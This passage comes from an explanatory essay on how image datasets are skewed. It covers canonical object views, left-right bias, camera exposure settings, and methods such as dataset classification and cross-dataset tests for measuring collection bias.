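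### The views people prefer

In 1981, long before web image collections existed, Palmer, Rosch and Chase introduced the idea of a canonical, or preferred, view in four experiments on about a dozen familiar objects. Blanz, Tarr and colleagues (1996) summarise the experiments in *What object attributes determine canonical views?* In the first, people judged 12 photographs of each object, taken from different directions. In the second, they imagined the object and described how much of its front, side, top and so on they could see. In the third, they photographed the object themselves. People favoured the same views in all three experiments, mostly oblique ones that show several surfaces. In the fourth, people took longer to name objects shown from views that had scored worse on the earlier measures.

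People strongly preferred some views of a horse to others, liking a slightly off-axis side view best and a view from above least. Their ratings of the 12 horse photographs ranged from 1.60 to 6.36 on a scale from 1 (best) to 7 (worst), according to Mezuman and Weiss (2012) in *Learning about Canonical Views from Internet Image Collections*.

Blanz and colleagues let people choose any angle instead of picking from a fixed set. In their first experiment, 64 people in Tübingen turned three-dimensional models on a screen until they had the view they would use in a sales brochure. The preferred views of cars, chairs and a cow formed clear clusters. Each cluster's average elevation was 8 to 15 degrees, and its average azimuth was 35 to 42 degrees from the front, except for one cluster of chairs seen head-on. People also kept familiar objects upright, with 85 percent of chairs and 68 percent of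 cars within five degrees of vertical.

These elevations are low. Blanz and colleagues calculate that a standing person would see a chair at their average elevation from about seven metres away, which is farther than most living rooms allow. They warn that their set-up may have lowered the angle, because participants looked at the screen almost horizontally and the software drew each chair as if from 4.3 metres away. Even so, the view of a chair in a brochure probably differs from what someone sees when about to sit on it.

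Their second experiment casts doubt on the idea that each object has a single canonical view. Forty-five people read an object's name, imagined the object, and then turned the model to match what they had imagined. They chose far more straight front and side views than the brochure group. The preferred view changed most for the shoe. The brochure group usually showed its outer side, as if it were on someone else's foot, but people who imagined a shoe mostly saw it from straight above, as its wearer does. The instructions said "right shoe", which may have prompted them to think of their own feet. Palmer and colleagues had found the same preferences in both tasks. The brochure task is the better guide to web photographs, since many people who post a picture of an object also want it to look good.

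### Whether web photographs match

Mezuman and Weiss tested whether people post the views they prefer in the laboratory. They searched Google Images for the 12 kinds of object they list from the 1981 study, took the top 400 results for four of them and the top 100 for the rest, and sorted the pictures by hand into groups with similar views. For 11 of the 12 objects, the largest group showed the laboratory favourite or its mirror image. The exception was the horse, whose most common view online had received the second-best rating.

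This is good evidence that the two preferences agree, but it concerns only the most common view of each object. That view could account for 80 percent of the pictures or only 20, and the difference matters a great deal for training. The search engine's ranking might also have contributed to the result. Mezuman and Weiss checked this with pictures from Yahoo and ImageNet, which shared almost no images with the Google set. ImageNet's annotators had not been asked to choose particular views. Both sources again showed mostly canonical views.

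Sorting by hand was too slow for hundreds of categories, so they automated most of it. They described each picture with 512 numbers that record how strong the edges are in each direction and in each part of the frame. For a picture with description x, they then calculated

f(x) = (1/n) Σ exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖² / 2σ²)

where the sum runs over all n pictures in the category and σ sets how close two pictures must be to count as similar. The picture with the highest f has the most near neighbours. A person then looked at it alongside those neighbours and decided whether they really showed the same view. On the original 12 objects, this method found the same favourite as hand sorting in 10 cases.

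Mezuman and Weiss applied the method to ImageNet pictures of 552 kinds of mammal and 54 other categories. In more than 60 percent of the categories, the favourite view was straight from the side or front, often of an animal's face. In only about 20 percent, the favourite view was oblique. Close-ups of faces were common for cats and apes but less common for large animals such as horses. Both percentages exclude categories in which the person could not confirm a favourite view.

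### Why these views and not others

Mezuman and Weiss used their results to test two explanations from the 1981 study. One is that people prefer the view that gives the most information about an object's shape. Computer graphics researchers have turned this idea into formulas, several of which Schelling, Hermosilla and colleagues (2020) compare in *Enabling Viewpoint Learning through Dynamic Label Generation*. The simplest is the visibility ratio, the visible area of an object's surface divided by its total area. A cube seen face-on shows one of its six faces and scores 1/6, while the same cube seen from a corner shows three faces and scores 1/2. Another measure, viewpoint entropy, is

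−Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the object's area in the picture that surface i takes up. A face-on cube scores 0 and an even corner view scores log₂ 3, or about 1.58. Schelling and colleagues cite user studies in which entropy agreed well with people's preferences and the visibility ratio somewhat less well.

Information about shape can't be the whole explanation, because a cube seen from a lower corner reveals as much of its shape as one seen from an upper corner. Yet the participants in Blanz's study viewed cars almost exclusively from above the horizontal, but chose views of aircraft from both above and below. The most common views on the web also count against this explanation. A side view of a dog shows two of its four legs, and a small step to the left or right would reveal the others.

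A second explanation is that people prefer the view they see most often. This accounts for the aircraft, but Mezuman and Weiss argue that it fails for many other things. People usually look down on dogs, but the favourite photographs are often taken from the dog's own height. Pedestrians see vehicles from the side and drivers see them from behind, but the favourite view is from an oblique angle. The argument is plausible, but it depends on the researchers' own sense of how people usually see dogs and cars, as they had no count of everyday views.

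Experiments with invented objects help separate the effects of shape and experience on which views people prefer. Blanz and colleagues found that people had no shared favourite view of such objects and no preferred way up, but avoided views in which one part hid another or a flat shape appeared edge-on. This suggests that shape rules out certain views, while experience with the object plays a large part in the choice among the rest.

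The third explanation is that people prefer views that suit how they would use the object. If so, right-handed people should prefer a teapot with its handle on the right, and left-handed people one with its handle on the left. In the brochure task, 13 of 21 right-handed participants turned the handle to the right, and 7 of 14 left-handed participants turned it to the left. These small differences could easily be due to chance.

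Genova, Savva and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Where to Look*, cite an experiment by Ehinger and Oliva in which people chose the most desirable direction to face within panoramas. They tended to choose directions that showed the most open space, often along a walkable path. If photographers of rooms do the same, a collection will contain many photographs taken across the full length of a bedroom and few taken from the pillow, where the occupant spends a third of the day.

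### Back to the handle

These findings don't explain why the mugs in Google's images pointed right. Mezuman and Weiss counted a view and its mirror image as the same, so the match they found between laboratory and web views can't reveal a preference for left or right. In the brochure task, which is the closest to web photography, right-handed participants chose 110 left-side views and 108 right-side views across all objects.

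The imagination task did produce a strong preference. Of 33 right-handed participants, 26 imagined the teapot with its handle on the right, 26 imagined a car from its left side, and 24 imagined a cow from its left side. Right-handed people apparently imagine most things facing left, and a teapot whose spout faces left has its handle on the right, so the teapot preference probably doesn't come from how people use teapots. Blanz and colleagues had no explanation for the left-facing tendency. Six of the 11 left-handed participants also imagined the handle on the right, where it would be awkward for them to grasp.

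*Visual Chirality*, by Lin, Sun and colleagues (2020), measures left-right skew in ordinary photographs. They trained a neural network to tell original pictures from mirrored copies, using about 700,000 Instagram photographs of people. If every arrangement were as common as its mirror image, no network could exceed 50 percent accuracy. Theirs reached 80 percent on new Instagram pictures, and a version trained and tested on pictures without detectable text reached 74 percent. On a more general set of Flickr photographs, the version trained without text reached only 55 percent, so the skew is much weaker there or takes a different form.

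An early version of the network scored 92 percent, partly by picking up traces of image compression near the edges of pictures, which had nothing to do with the scene. Lin and colleagues reduced this effect by cropping pictures at random. Many of the remaining clues come from the world rather than from photography, such as watches on left wrists and shirts that button on a consistent side, and would also appear in a fair sample of everyday scenes. The mug's bias comes from photography. Lin and colleagues point out that images of an object with one plane of symmetry become skewed when people view it from only one side of that plane. They did not test mugs, but the point applies to them because a mug's plane of symmetry runs through its handle.

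*Turning the other lobe* reports a similar skew in pictures of brains. An exhaustive Google Images search for side views of the brain returned 425 images, and 80 percent of them faced right. The skew was also present in pictures without a head. Suggested reasons include aesthetics, the habit of reading from left to right, and whatever makes people turn to one side in portraits. The skew in pictures of mugs may instead come from something like sellers copying the layout of each other's catalogues, but nobody appears to have tested this. Whatever its cause, this kind of skew is unusually easy to remove, because mirroring half of the training pictures evens it out.

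### Habits that differ between collections

Torralba and Efros's experiment with cars shows that photographers' habits are not identical in every collection, although the two had suspected they might be similar. They cut the cars out of pictures from five collections and trained a classifier to tell which collection each car came from. It was right 61 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. Among the cars that were easiest to classify, those from Caltech-101 were mostly in side view, and those from PASCAL were at unusual angles. LabelMe's cars resembled SUN's but were often partly hidden by small objects.

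The 61 percent does not measure viewpoint alone. ImageNet's most recognisable cars were racing cars, so the kind of car differed too, and the cut-out pictures could also differ in sharpness or colour. The cars that a classifier most easily assigns to a collection are also extreme cases. A proper comparison would record the azimuth and elevation of every car in each collection and compare the distributions. Claims about viewpoint in larger collections often lack such figures too. *Objaverse* (2022), which presents a large library of three-dimensional models, describes ImageNet's objects as generally "photographed from a forward-facing, canonical, orientation" but gives no count.

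Framing is easier to check, by lining up all the pictures in a category and averaging the colour at each position. If the object appears in different places and sizes, the result is a featureless blur, but if it always appears in the same place, its outline remains visible. Torralba averaged the pictures in 100 of the Caltech-101 categories. Ponce, Berg and colleagues (2006) report in *Dataset Issues in Object Recognition* that, judging by these averages, most objects had a uniform size and orientation within their category and lacked rich backgrounds.

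Torralba and Efros call centring the object in the frame the best-known capture bias, and they found such bias especially in professional photographs and in pictures from keyword searches. Both come from people who set out to show a particular thing. Objects that happen to be in a picture should be less skewed in viewpoint, just as they are in size. PASCAL's oddly angled cars show that a collection can avoid the standard view of an object, although it isn't clear from the experiment how PASCAL did so.

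### Shutter speed, aperture and ISO

Once the camera is in place, either the photographer or the camera's software sets the exposure. Shutter speed is how long the sensor collects light. Aperture is the size of the opening in the lens, and its F-number goes up as the opening gets smaller. ISO is the camera's sensitivity setting, and higher values give a brighter but grainier picture. Photographers count changes in stops, each of which doubles or halves the exposure. A standard formula combines the three settings into an exposure value:

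EV = log₂(F² / t) − log₂(ISO / 100)

where F is the F-number and t is the exposure time in seconds. For F/8, 1/125 of a second and ISO 100, the result is about 13. Halving the time and doubling the ISO leaves it unchanged, so very different settings can produce pictures that look almost the same.

For *SNAP* (2025), Kotseruba and Tsotsos gathered the camera settings of pictures in 13 collections, including ImageNet, COCO and LAION-400M. Cameras usually store these settings in the picture file, and Flickr also keeps them. Most pictures were taken at a few standard settings, such as F/2.8 or F/5.6, ISO 100 or 200, and 1/60 or 1/125 of a second. Photographers used some form of automatic exposure for 72 percent of the pictures and full manual control for 26 percent. Most exposure values were typical of well-lit rooms and outdoor scenes.

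Of the 1.3 billion pictures in the 13 collections, only 44.7 million, or 3.3 percent, still had all three settings attached. The share was 62 percent in a collection taken from Flickr and 1.4 percent in LAION-400M. Pictures that keep their settings may come disproportionately from keen photographers, who would use manual control more than most people. The peaks at standard values also occur partly because cameras offer settings in fixed steps.

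The fair comparison for camera settings in web photographs is with the cameras that a recogniser will depend on, because everyday scenes have light levels but no shutter speeds or other settings of their own. A security camera in a dim car park or a cheap webcam facing a window produces many pictures that a person would delete rather than upload.

To find out whether this matters, Kotseruba and Tsotsos photographed 100 scenes in a blacked-out room. Each scene had two to five objects of the same kind, such as cups, ties or laptops, on a table covered with plain grey cloth. Two LED panels lit the table at either 1,000 lux, about as bright as an overcast day, or 10 lux, about the level of twilight. With the camera on a tripod, they took pictures using combinations of 18 shutter speeds, seven ISO values and five apertures. They discarded pictures that were more than 95 percent pure black or pure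 white, which left 37,558. They used canonical poses with little clutter so that viewpoint would not affect the results.

Only two of the 23 recognisers tested did as well on these pictures as on ImageNet. The accuracy of the others fell by 10 to 50 percent. Much of the loss came from pictures that were too dark or too bright. On pictures within two stops of the best exposure, eight of the top ten recognisers matched or beat their ImageNet scores. Some of the remaining loss was unrelated to exposure. For example, recognisers trained on ImageNet often mistook modern phones for iPods, because most of ImageNet's pictures date from before 2009 and its "phone" category is full of flip phones.

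The recognisers also gave different answers to pictures that looked the same. Kotseruba and Tsotsos grouped pictures of each scene by exposure and called a recogniser unstable on a group if the standard deviation of its score was greater than the mean. Even the five best recognisers were unstable on nearly 10 percent of the groups, and some others on more than 20 percent. These figures probably understate the problem, because a recogniser that is right on 60 percent of near-identical pictures counts as stable. When each answer is either right or wrong and a share p is right, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), which exceeds p only if p is below one half.

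The third part of the study compared people with 13 vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. The questions asked what the objects were and how many there were. Forty-three people answered them for 8,600 of the pictures, after seeing each for a fifth of a second. They were right 66 percent of the time on average. Four of the models equalled or beat that, and the best scored 77 percent. At the exposure where people did best, however, they scored 89 percent, while the three leading models scored between 77 and 80 percent.

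The averages reverse this order because people could see almost nothing in the darkest pictures and scored no better than chance on them. On over-exposed pictures, they did better than nearly all the models. An average over SNAP gives a nearly black picture as much weight as a normal one, so it does not predict who would do better in ordinary use. The short viewing time also lowered people's scores. Kotseruba and Tsotsos chose it to limit how much the brain could reprocess each picture, which made the comparison with models fairer but understates what people can do. The models were open and had at most eight billion parameters, which makes them small and old by late 2026, so their scores do not describe current systems. The experiment also used only one camera model, and phones and webcams may behave differently.

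### Rare, unphotographed and uninformative views

A collection can lack a view for several reasons, only some of which are faults. Only mechanics often see the underside of a car, so that view has low probability under p(x | y), the distribution of everyday views. A fair collection would contain few such pictures. Leaving them out entirely is a small error, although a recogniser for a repair shop would need them.

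People see few things more often than their own shoes from above, but they seldom photograph this view. The same is probably true of a dog seen from standing height or a mug seen by the person drinking from it. For these views p is large but the chance of selection s(x) is small, so their absence is a bias. They come up constantly when a recogniser is in use but seldom appear in its training data, although people recognise them easily.

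Other views don't show enough for anyone to identify the object. If a mug's handle is directly behind it, a level view shows a plain cylinder that could be a beaker or a pencil pot. For a mug with a radius of four centimetres and a thin handle that extends seven centimetres from the centre, the body hides the handle whenever the handle points within about 35 degrees of directly away from the viewer. That covers 19 percent of azimuths, so a collection of level views taken evenly from all sides would show nearly one mug in five without a handle. Photographers have a good reason to avoid these views, and a recogniser that fails on a tight crop of one has not necessarily learned anything wrong. In a whole kitchen scene, steam or a teaspoon might be enough to identify the mug.

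A picture can contain enough information to identify an object even when people can't recognise it. People did no better than chance on SNAP's nearly black pictures, but one large recogniser named the objects correctly more than 70 percent of the time, presumably because the pixel values differed by amounts too small for people to see on a screen.

Tests that rotate objects at random mix everyday views with unusual ones. *Objaverse* includes a test that shows each object from 12 random orientations against a plain background, so upside-down chairs and the undersides of cars can appear alongside familiar views. A low score on such a test shows that a recogniser depends on viewpoint. To estimate how often it would fail in a kitchen, one would have to weight each orientation by how often people see it, and nobody has measured those frequencies.

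## Measuring how skewed a collection is

Few image collections record details such as which way a mug faces or whether a bed is made, so researchers usually measure skew indirectly. Some test how easily a program can tell one collection's pictures from another's, or how badly a recogniser trained on one collection does on pictures from elsewhere. Others look for oddities within a single collection. These measures define skew differently, so a collection can do well on one and badly on another.

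### Naming the collection

In dataset classification, a program learns to identify which collection a picture came from. Torralba and Efros introduced the test in 2011 as a game called "Name That Dataset". They took 1,000 pictures from each of 12 collections and trained a linear classifier, which adds up weighted features of a picture and chooses the collection with the highest total. On new pictures, the best version was right 39 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent for guessing. The classifier's accuracy showed no sign of levelling off as they added training pictures. It mostly confused similar collections, such as Caltech-101 and its successor Caltech-256. In a test on cropped pictures of cars, they scored 61 percent, which showed that the collections differed in more than their mix of subjects.

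In *A Deeper Look at Dataset Bias* (2015), Tommasi, Patricia and colleagues repeated the game with picture features from a neural network. These features described the pictures better than the older hand-designed ones, and they also separated the collections much better.

In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, Zhuang Liu and Kaiming He played the game with much larger collections that were supposed to be varied. Their main trio was YFCC100M, DataComp-1B and CC12M, a set of 12 million captioned web pictures. They trained a network on a million pictures from each collection and tested it on another 10,000 from each. Its accuracy was 84.7 percent, compared with 33 percent for guessing. They also tried all 20 trios from a pool of six collections, and accuracy was above 80 percent in 16 of them. The lowest score, 62.8 percent, came from a trio that included both DataComp and LAION, which draw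 on the same crawl of the web.

A network with only 7,000 parameters, compared with 27 million in the main one, still reached 72.4 percent accuracy. Twenty volunteers, all researchers with a background in machine learning, averaged 45.4 percent when they classified 100 pictures each, even though they could browse as many labelled examples as they liked. The 14 with experience in computer vision did no better than the others.

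A short formula shows what the accuracy measures. If qᵢ(x) is the distribution of pictures in collection i, and K collections supply equal numbers of test pictures, the best accuracy that any classifier could achieve is

(1/K) Σ maxᵢ qᵢ(x)

where the sum runs over all possible pictures x. This equals 1/K if the collections are identical and 1 if they have no kind of picture in common. A real network can only do as well or worse, apart from luck in the test sample, so its accuracy sets a lower limit on how much the collections differ. But the formula takes no account of what the difference is. If one collection had a faint mark in the corner of every picture, a classifier could identify it perfectly, even if its scenes were exactly like everyone else's.

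### Content or file size

Anyone who concludes from a high score that a collection's content is skewed must assume that the network did not just memorise pictures, that it relied on what they show, and that the collections ought to match.

To rule out memorisation, Liu and He drew three "pseudo-datasets" at random from YFCC as a control and trained a network to tell them apart. With up to 10,000 pictures in each, the network could memorise every training picture, but it scored about 33 percent on new ones, which is chance. With 100,000 in each, it could not memorise the training pictures. On the real collections, more training pictures raised the accuracy on new ones, so the network must have found patterns that each collection's pictures share.

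Whether the collections should match depends on what they are for. Torralba and Efros assumed that all of them are meant to represent the same visual world. If so, when two collections differ, at least one is skewed, though the test doesn't show which. Liu and He chose collections meant for general training, which makes the assumption reasonable.

The main dispute is whether the network relied on content. Liu and He blurred the pictures, shrank them, added noise or altered the colours, and trained a new network each time. Accuracy was still 78.4 percent at 64 × 64 pixels and 68.4 percent at 32 × 32. They concluded that technical traces such as compression were not the main cue.

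Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024), in *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, tried to find out which kinds of information reveal the collection a picture came from. They converted the pictures from the same three collections into forms that keep only some of the information, then trained a classifier on each form. They trained their classifiers for less time, so accuracy on the original pictures was 82.0 percent rather than 84.7.

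| What the classifier received | Accuracy (percent) |
|---|---|
| Original picture | 82.0 |
| Outlines of objects | 73.2 |
| Estimated distance of each pixel from the camera | 73.1 |
| Map showing the kind of thing at each pixel | 69.8 |
| Paragraph describing the picture | 66.1 |
| One-sentence caption | 63.8 |
| Boxes around objects, with their names | 61.9 |
| Pixels in random order | 52.2 |
| List of the kinds of object present | about 52 |
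| Average colour | 48.5 |
| Nothing (guessing) | 33.3 |

A language model wrote the descriptions and captions from the pictures. Outlines and distances identified a picture's collection even more reliably than object names did, so the collections differ in the layout of their scenes as well as in their contents. YFCC's pictures contained the widest variety of objects and were more often outdoors. DataComp's contained the fewest kinds of object and often showed a product on a plain background. Zeng and colleagues suggest that DataComp's filter caused this by favouring pictures similar to those in ImageNet.

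Amir Hossein Saleknia and Mohammad Sabokrou object in *What Are We Really Measuring?* that the networks rely heavily on the original size of the image file. They found it odd that a network with 7,000 parameters beat people at a task thought to require understanding content. They found that each collection has a characteristic range of image sizes. Images are all resized before they enter a network, usually to 224 × 224 pixels, but resizing leaves traces. An image enlarged from 100 pixels across looks soft, while one reduced from 640 keeps crisp edges.

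They tested this idea in three experiments with networks that scored 84 to 87 percent on the usual three datasets. In the first, they generated abstract textures that depicted nothing. Of 1,000 such pictures at 100 × 100 pixels, a common size in DataComp, the networks assigned between 746 and 831 to DataComp. At 640 × 640, a size more typical of CC12M, they assigned roughly half to CC12M. This shows that the networks can use resolution, but not how much they rely on it when a picture also has recognisable content, such as a beach, because a network that has to choose one of three answers will use whatever cue is left.

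In the second experiment, Saleknia and Sabokrou shrank every picture to 112 × 112 pixels before enlarging it to 224 × 224, and accuracy fell to between 68 and 72 percent, still twice the rate for guessing. Some of that drop may be due to the loss of detail rather than the loss of traces of the original size.

The third experiment tested only the information that resizing removes. The researchers reduced each picture to 224 × 224, enlarged it back to its original size and calculated the difference between the two versions. Networks trained on these differences alone scored 88 to 89 percent, higher than networks trained on the pictures themselves. An image that was small to begin with loses almost nothing when resized, so the strength of the difference nearly reveals the original size. But the difference also contains fine detail, concentrated at the edges of objects, and outlines alone were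 enough for 73 percent in Zeng's experiment. The result therefore shows that resolution is a powerful cue, but content may be one too.

To measure content separately, Saleknia and Sabokrou used DINOv2, a network trained to describe different crops and colourings of a picture in the same way. They grouped its descriptions into three clusters without using any information about which collection each picture came from. The best match between clusters and collections scored 46.95 percent. The same method scored 81.8 percent on a standard test with ten kinds of object, so it can find categories when they are distinct. They concluded that most of the reported difference between the collections disappears once technical traces are excluded.

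Clustering does seem to ignore resolution. When Saleknia and Sabokrou used software to make sharper, larger copies of DataComp's pictures, clustering did not separate the copies from the originals, while a classifier trained on the same DINOv2 descriptions was right 77 percent of the time. But clustering can also miss real differences in content, because it follows the largest differences among pictures, even if they have nothing to do with which collection a picture came from. Suppose two collections contain bedrooms and kitchens in equal numbers, and 80 percent of the rooms are tidy in one and 20 percent in the other. Two clusters would probably separate bedrooms from kitchens, which gives a score of 50 percent, no better than guessing. Sorting by tidiness alone would be right 80 percent of the time. Saleknia and Sabokrou partly answer this objection by trying every number of clusters from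 two to ten, and they found only a weak match with the collections each time. But a difference in tidiness may be too small beside the differences between rooms to form its own cluster at any of those settings.

Zeng's results also suggest that clustering understates the difference between the collections. A classifier given only a picture's average colour scored slightly higher than clustering, and one given only a one-sentence caption scored 17 points higher. The caption contains no pixels, so traces of resizing can't reach the classifier directly. Some captions may have mentioned blur, but that can hardly explain a score 30 points above guessing. Saleknia and Sabokrou define semantic bias as the degree to which high-level content alone distinguishes the collections, and captions test this more directly than clusters do.

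Content alone is therefore enough to identify the right collection about two times in three. Captions leave out most of what a picture shows, so file size alone does not explain the remaining gap of 16 to 18 points between captions and pictures.

### Traces of the camera

Technical traces can still affect how a recogniser handles content. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, examined 47 encoders, networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers for other programs to use. A simple classifier could often predict from these numbers how strongly the picture had been compressed, sharpened or resized. Encoders trained on captioned pictures, like CLIP, kept the most of this information, and with several of them the classifier was over 80 percent accurate on each of the three properties.

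The encoders also preserved information about the camera. Ramos and colleagues covered the central 95 percent of each picture so that the classifier could not use the photograph's subject. With each of the caption-trained encoders, the classifier could still identify the camera's maker from the remaining border more than 20 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for guessing among the nine makers.

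They also photographed 730 objects and scenes twice, once with a modern smartphone and once with an older digital camera. Given one picture, an encoder had to find the other picture of the same subject among pictures of different subjects. One encoder was almost always right when the wrong answers and the given picture came from different types of camera, but its accuracy fell below 85 percent when they came from the same type. It sometimes chose a picture from the same type of camera over the one of the same subject.

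In another test, compression affected how pictures were classified mainly when one category's pictures were compressed to a different level from all the others. When compression varied at random across categories, accuracy fell only slightly. File traces therefore matter most when they coincide with a category, as they might if a collection took its mugs from shop catalogues and its dogs from phones. Encoders trained without captions or labels were the least affected, perhaps because their training included heavy changes to colour and cropping.

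### Training on one collection, testing on another

Cross-dataset generalisation measures skew by training a recogniser on one collection, testing it on others, and seeing how much performance falls. Torralba and Efros did this with six collections and two categories, cars and people. For cars, they trained each recogniser on 500 pictures with a car and 2,000 without, then tested it on 50 with and 1,000 without.

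They scored the results by average precision, which measures how well a recogniser ranks pictures with cars above pictures without them. Going down the ranked list, they calculated the share of pictures so far that contained cars each time they came to a picture with a car. The score is the average of these shares, out of 100. A random ranking would score about 5 here.

| Training collection | Score on its own test pictures | Average score on the other five | Drop |
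|---|---|---|---|
| SUN | 28.2 | 19.8 | 30% |
| LabelMe | 34.0 | 24.5 | 28% |
| PASCAL | 35.2 | 32.6 | 7% |
| ImageNet | 57.4 | 34.4 | 40% |
| Caltech-101 | 96.9 | 26.7 | 73% |
| MSRC | 68.4 | 26.8 | 61% |
| Average | 53.4 | 27.5 | 48% |

Caltech-101 was the worst of the collections compared. A recogniser trained on it was nearly perfect on Caltech-101's own images but did worse on other collections than one trained on PASCAL, which scored only 35.2 on PASCAL's own images.

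The size of the drop depends on the difficulty of the tests as well as on skew. A recogniser of people trained on ImageNet scored 20.7 on ImageNet and averaged 33.9 on the other collections, mainly because the people in Caltech-101 and MSRC, another early collection of photographed objects, were easy to find. By this measure, ImageNet would have negative bias. Comparing recognisers on the same test pictures is fairer. On SUN's cars, the recogniser trained on SUN scored 28.2 and the other five averaged 10.6. On PASCAL's cars, the recogniser trained on ImageNet scored 36.0, slightly more than the one trained on PASCAL.

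Tommasi and colleagues raise another problem, which is that a percentage drop hides the starting point. A fall of 75 percent means something different for a recogniser that started at 100 than for one that started at 25. They propose this score instead:

CD = 1 / (1 + exp(−(Self − Others)/100))

Self is the score on the recogniser's own collection, and Others is the average score on the rest. A value above 0.5 indicates bias. The scale is described as running from 0 to 1, but the largest possible difference, 100 points, gives only 0.73. The formula ranks collections in the same order as plain subtraction, so its real contribution is to replace the percentage with the difference in points.

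Their experiments also show that the result depends on the category. A recogniser trained on cars from ETH80, a collection of toys photographed in a laboratory, scored 93.5 on MSRC's real cars, but one trained on ETH80's cows scored 4.1 on MSRC's cows. Toy cars are shaped much like real ones, while living cows bend and vary. A single figure for how skewed ETH80 is would therefore be misleading.

Liu and He repeated the experiment on their six large collections. The collections have no categories in common, so Liu and He trained networks to match altered versions of the same picture and measured the remaining error, called the loss. The network trained on a collection always had the lowest loss on that collection's pictures. For YFCC, its loss was 1.76, compared with 1.94 to 2.33 for networks trained on the other collections. Web-scale collections are therefore still not interchangeable, but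 a difference in loss can't be converted into a number of misnamed objects.

### The market value of a training image

Torralba and Efros also expressed skew as an exchange rate. They asked how many pictures from another collection it takes to replace one from the collection used for testing. Let APᵢⱼ(n) be the average precision on collection j of a recogniser trained on n examples from collection i. The value of an example from i on the "market" of j is the number α for which

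APⱼⱼ(n) = APᵢⱼ(n/α)

For cars, a LabelMe example was worth 0.26 of a PASCAL example on PASCAL's test. PASCAL had 1,250 training examples of cars, so matching them would take about 4,800 from LabelMe (1,250/0.26). Performance rises slowly with the amount of data, and Torralba and Efros estimated that a modest further improvement would need ten times as many LabelMe examples, or roughly 50,000.

The relative value of training images from two collections depends on which collection is used for testing. A PASCAL car image was worth 0.88 of an ImageNet one on ImageNet's test, but an ImageNet car image was worth only 0.40 of a PASCAL one on PASCAL's. Every outside example was worth less than a native one, and outside car images were worth nothing on Caltech-101's test. Torralba and Efros point out that outside examples need not be worth less, since a more varied collection could in principle supply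 better examples than the native one.

A single exchange rate makes sense only if the two learning curves have the same shape. On a logarithmic scale for n, multiplying the number of examples by a constant moves a curve sideways, and Torralba and Efros estimated α from the shift that best aligned the two curves. If the outside curve flattens below the native one, no number of extra outside examples will close the gap, and their value falls to zero at the native level of performance. This could happen if the outside collection had no pictures of some kind of car that the test includes.

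These values are also relative to other collections. A high value measured against PASCAL would mean that a picture resembles PASCAL's pictures, but PASCAL is itself a selection from Flickr.

### Checks on a single collection

Some tests need only one collection. If a program can identify an object from a piece of the picture too small to show it, the collection contains clues that have little to do with the object's form. For *Comparison of dataset bias in object recognition benchmarks*, Model and Shamir (2015) cut a 20 × 20 pixel square from the centre of every picture in nine collections. People could not recognise anything in these patches, but a program that calculated 2,885 properties of each patch did better than chance on all nine collections. Its margin over chance differed greatly between collections.

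On COIL-100, a set of laboratory photographs of 100 household objects against a black background, the classifier named the right object 70.6 percent of the time, compared with 1 percent for guessing. On Caltech-101 it was right 4.5 percent of the time, where guessing also gives 1 percent. PASCAL did best by this measure because accuracy was closest to chance, at 7.6 percent compared with 5.3 percent for guessing.

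A patch from the centre usually falls on the object, so it may contain legitimate clues such as fur or paintwork. Model and Shamir checked for this by training the program to tell cars from animals with patches from one collection and testing it on another. It was right 63 to 73 percent of the time within a collection but 48 to 52 percent across collections, where guessing gives 50. If it had recognised fur, it should have done better than guessing across collections too, so it had probably learned something specific to each collection, such as lighting or image processing.

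NEC Animals, another laboratory collection, provides cleaner evidence because the corner of each picture shows only a standard background. From a corner patch, the program identified the correct object out of 60 about a third of the time. Most web photographs have no such empty corner, so *Identifying Bias in Deep Neural Networks Using Image Transforms* (Erukude, Joshi and Shamir, 2024) proposes filtering whole pictures mathematically to separate background traces from visible content.

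Patch tests measure skew as a technical regularity associated with a category. They are good at finding laboratory artefacts, but a collection in which every bed is made would pass if the photographs came from enough different cameras.

*REVISE* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2020) presents a tool for auditing the visible content of an image collection. Given the images and their labels, the tool reports how often objects occur, how large they are, which ones appear together and how many kinds of scene they appear in. It also examines how people and places are portrayed. The user then decides which patterns matter.

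The tool measures object size as the share of the picture each object fills, then divides all objects in the collection into five equal groups from smallest to largest. If size did not depend on category, each category would have 20 percent of its objects in the largest group. In COCO, that group contains objects that fill more than 9.3 percent of the picture, and it includes 77 percent of aeroplanes and 73 percent of pizzas. Wang and colleagues trace the aeroplane figure to a shortage of pictures of planes in the sky. They suggest searching for "airplane" together with "kite", or for planes above mountains or desert.

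The two figures are nearly the same but probably call for different responses. Most people see planes far more often small and overhead than close up on the tarmac, so COCO's planes are probably skewed relative to everyday scenes. But a pizza does fill much of the view of someone about to eat it. REVISE compares a category with the rest of the collection, so it can help users identify categories to check but can't establish what the right share would be. Its results also depend on what annotators recorded.

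The geographical check is more informative about who took the pictures. YFCC contains photographs from 196 countries, and Wang and colleagues estimate that in about 47 percent of these countries, visitors rather than residents took most of the photographs. Visitors probably photograph more landmarks and hotel rooms than kitchens, although the tool does not measure this.

### Skews that collections share

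The selection function explains why comparing collections with each other can't reveal a skew they have in common. For a given category, collection i has the distribution qᵢ(x) = sᵢ(x) p(x) / Zᵢ, where p is the distribution of everyday scenes and sᵢ is the chance that a scene gets into the collection. Suppose that each chance has two factors, sᵢ(x) = c(x) tᵢ(x), where c stands for habits that all photographers share and tᵢ for whatever is peculiar to the collection. Dividing one distribution by the other gives

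q₁(x) / q₂(x) = (Z₂/Z₁) × t₁(x) / t₂(x)

The everyday distribution and the shared habits both cancel out. The best possible dataset classifier needs only ratios of this kind, so even that classifier would give no information about c.

Suppose that 20 percent of real bedrooms are tidy, and that two collections each contain 80 percent tidy bedrooms but are otherwise alike. A classifier could not distinguish pictures from the two collections. A recogniser trained on either would do as well on the other as on its own, and pictures from each would be equally useful for training. All these measures would show no bias, although both collections reverse the real proportions of tidy and untidy rooms.

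As a control, Liu and He used three random samples of YFCC, which they describe as truly unbiased. The samples are unbiased only relative to one another, because each is as skewed toward outdoor scenes and holidays as YFCC itself.

To detect a shared skew, researchers need pictures that were not collected simply because a photographer wanted to take and share them. For the test collection ObjectNet, researchers asked people to photograph household objects in prescribed positions. Wearable cameras can also provide such pictures by recording whatever the wearer happens to face.

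### Footage from head-worn cameras

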